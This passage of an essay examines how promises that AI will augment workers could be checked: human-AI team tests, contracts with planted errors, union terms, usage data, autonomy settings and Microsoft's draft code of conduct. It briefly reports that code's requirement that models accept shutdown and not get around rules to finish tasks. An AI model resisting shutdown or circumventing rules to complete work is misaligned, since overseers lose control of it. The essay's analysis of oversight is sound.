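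If the pattern that Vaccaro and her co-authors found continues, people will reduce accuracy on more decisions as AI improves. The argument for human control would then depend less on accuracy. A customer may still want to appeal to a person who can answer for a decision, and a company may want someone who can stop a system that starts failing in a way nobody tested for, but a reviewer with five seconds per case can't do either.

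### Ways to check a promise of augmentation

In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue that comparing AI working alone with people working alone pushes developers towards replacing people. They want developers to also report how well people perform with the AI. Besides accuracy and speed, they would measure whether people learn anything, feel in control, and rely on the AI only when it is right. They cite research by Gagan Bansal and co-authors showing that people do not always perform best with the most accurate AI, since they find it harder to predict where a complex model will fail.

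Kulveit and colleagues suggest a first test that gives real software problems to people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI, either at the same time or in turn. The researchers would record how many problems each group solved and how often people were right to accept or reject the AI's suggestions. People who worked with AI would also attempt some problems without it beforehand and afterwards. If they did worse afterwards, a promise to make workers more capable would be false in one important sense, even if they had become much faster with the tool.

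Such a test could embarrass a developer but couldn't protect jobs, because Product A would fail as a teammate and still appeal to an employer that wanted to replace its workers. A score that included people's learning and sense of control would rank Product B higher, but only because the score's designers had decided that these were worth losing some accuracy for.

Buyers could write the promise of human control into their contracts. A city council that buys an AI system for assessing benefit claims could require the supplier to record how long staff look at each case and how often they change the result. Staff could meet a minimum review time by leaving cases open on the screen, so planting cases with known mistakes would be a better test, much as Anthropic did with its testers. If staff catch only 15 of 100 planted mistakes, their checks are nearly worthless, even though a person checks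 every decision. This method works only if the buyer wants to know how well staff catch mistakes, and a company that bought the system to cut costs has little reason to find out.

Workers have such a reason, and some have bargained over control as well as jobs. The bus workers' contracts described earlier protect employment and pay. The Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement with the Hollywood studios addressed control by letting writers refuse to use AI software and requiring studios to disclose when material they gave a writer was AI-generated. A support centre's union could ask for a minimum time per case and a right to reject the AI agent's decisions without penalty. Most employees in the United States have no union to negotiate such terms, and contractors in other countries would rarely be covered.

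Published usage data would help people who have no such bargaining power. If every large developer reported, as Anthropic does, how much its customers delegate, outsiders could see whether an "assistant" was taking over more of the work each year. But only employers could report how often people check the output.

In a 2023 policy memo, *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson proposed taxing employment and the ownership of machines and software more equally, because the American tax system favours machines. They also proposed public funding for research on tools that complement workers, and experts within government who could advise on whether products sold as complementing workers really do. Only the last proposal would check developers' promises. The others are meant to make such tools more profitable to build, which might lead more developers to keep their promises without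 anyone checking.

| Method | What it could reveal or change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of people and AI together | Whether people improve the result, notice mistakes and keep their skills | Employers may use the product differently |
| Terms in purchase contracts | Whether staff really catch errors | Buyers who want to cut staff won't ask |
| Worker bargaining | Time per case, the right to refuse, protection of jobs | Covers only workers with bargaining power |
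| Published usage data | How much users delegate, and whether this is rising | Doesn't show what people do with the output |
| Taxes and research funding | Which products are profitable to build | Cannot verify any particular promise |

### Whether steering technology is worth the cost

Critics of such policies have two good objections. First, recruiting people for tests takes far longer than running a program against a list of questions, and a developer that waits for the results may fall behind one that doesn't. Requiring a person's judgement can also reduce accuracy, which in medicine may mean missed diagnoses. Second, nobody can reliably steer how AI is developed. Gans disagreed with Acemoglu and colleagues about whom the AI tool for teachers would help, and officials would probably be no better at judging this.

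Kulveit and colleagues answer the first objection with three levels of testing. Developers would keep using cheap tests of AI alone to screen for basic abilities, then test designs on simulated people, and recruit real people mainly for systems close to release. This would cut the cost considerably. It would work less well for oversight because simulated people, as Kulveit and colleagues concede, probably don't reproduce human fatigue and bias properly. Those weaknesses made Anthropic's testers miss dangerous requests.

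The reply to the second objection is that governments and buyers don't have to predict how a technology will affect an entire labour market. They could set conditions on control, which they can observe much sooner. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) argues that developers can decide how independently an agent acts, separately from how capable it is. In Claude Code, for example, the same model can ask permission for every step or for none, and in August 2026 Anthropic changed the default for most of its individual and team subscribers from asking to not asking. A company could also tighten control by changing such a setting.

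I find this reply convincing about control but much less so about jobs. A rule that gives each reviewer ten minutes per item would preserve real authority and create work for more reviewers. But an employer could avoid the expense by dropping human review wherever the law allows it. The evidence from elasticities and patents gives little reason to think that tighter control over a product would determine how many people its customers employ.

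### What Microsoft and Google say and do

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models. The 37-page document is meant to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), in THE Journal, reports that the code ranks human control above finishing a task. Under the code, models must accept being shut down and fail at a task rather than get around the rules.

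This is more specific than a promise to empower people, and outsiders could test it by giving a model a task that it can complete only by breaking a rule. Microsoft had not used the draft in training, so there is no practice to compare it with yet. The code applies to the company's in-house models, as BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) notes, but Copilot products have often run on OpenAI's, so it covers less than a Copilot user might assume. A model that obeys people perfectly may also obey the employer rather than the employee. If a manager configures the system so that representatives can't reject its refunds, enforcing that setting is consistent with human control.

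According to Google figures reported in The Decoder's *75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, AI generates three quarters of the company's new code, up from a quarter in October 2024, and human developers then review it. In October 2026 Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

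The 88% doesn't necessarily mean that people had more control than at the company He and colleagues studied, where people reviewed 68% of changes and commented on 21%, because the figures measure different things. Someone who gives an agent a one-line instruction might count as steering it even if they never read the code that comes back.

Google DeepMind also gave the figure as evidence that AI was not yet speeding up its research much. The figure therefore describes what the AI still needed from people, and does not commit the company to keeping them involved once the AI needs less help. If it fell to 60% next year, engineers might have lost control of the code, or they might have stopped supervising routine changes to spend more time on the important ones. Telling which had happened would require knowing how long they spent on the remaining 60% and how often they changed or rejected what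 the AI had written.
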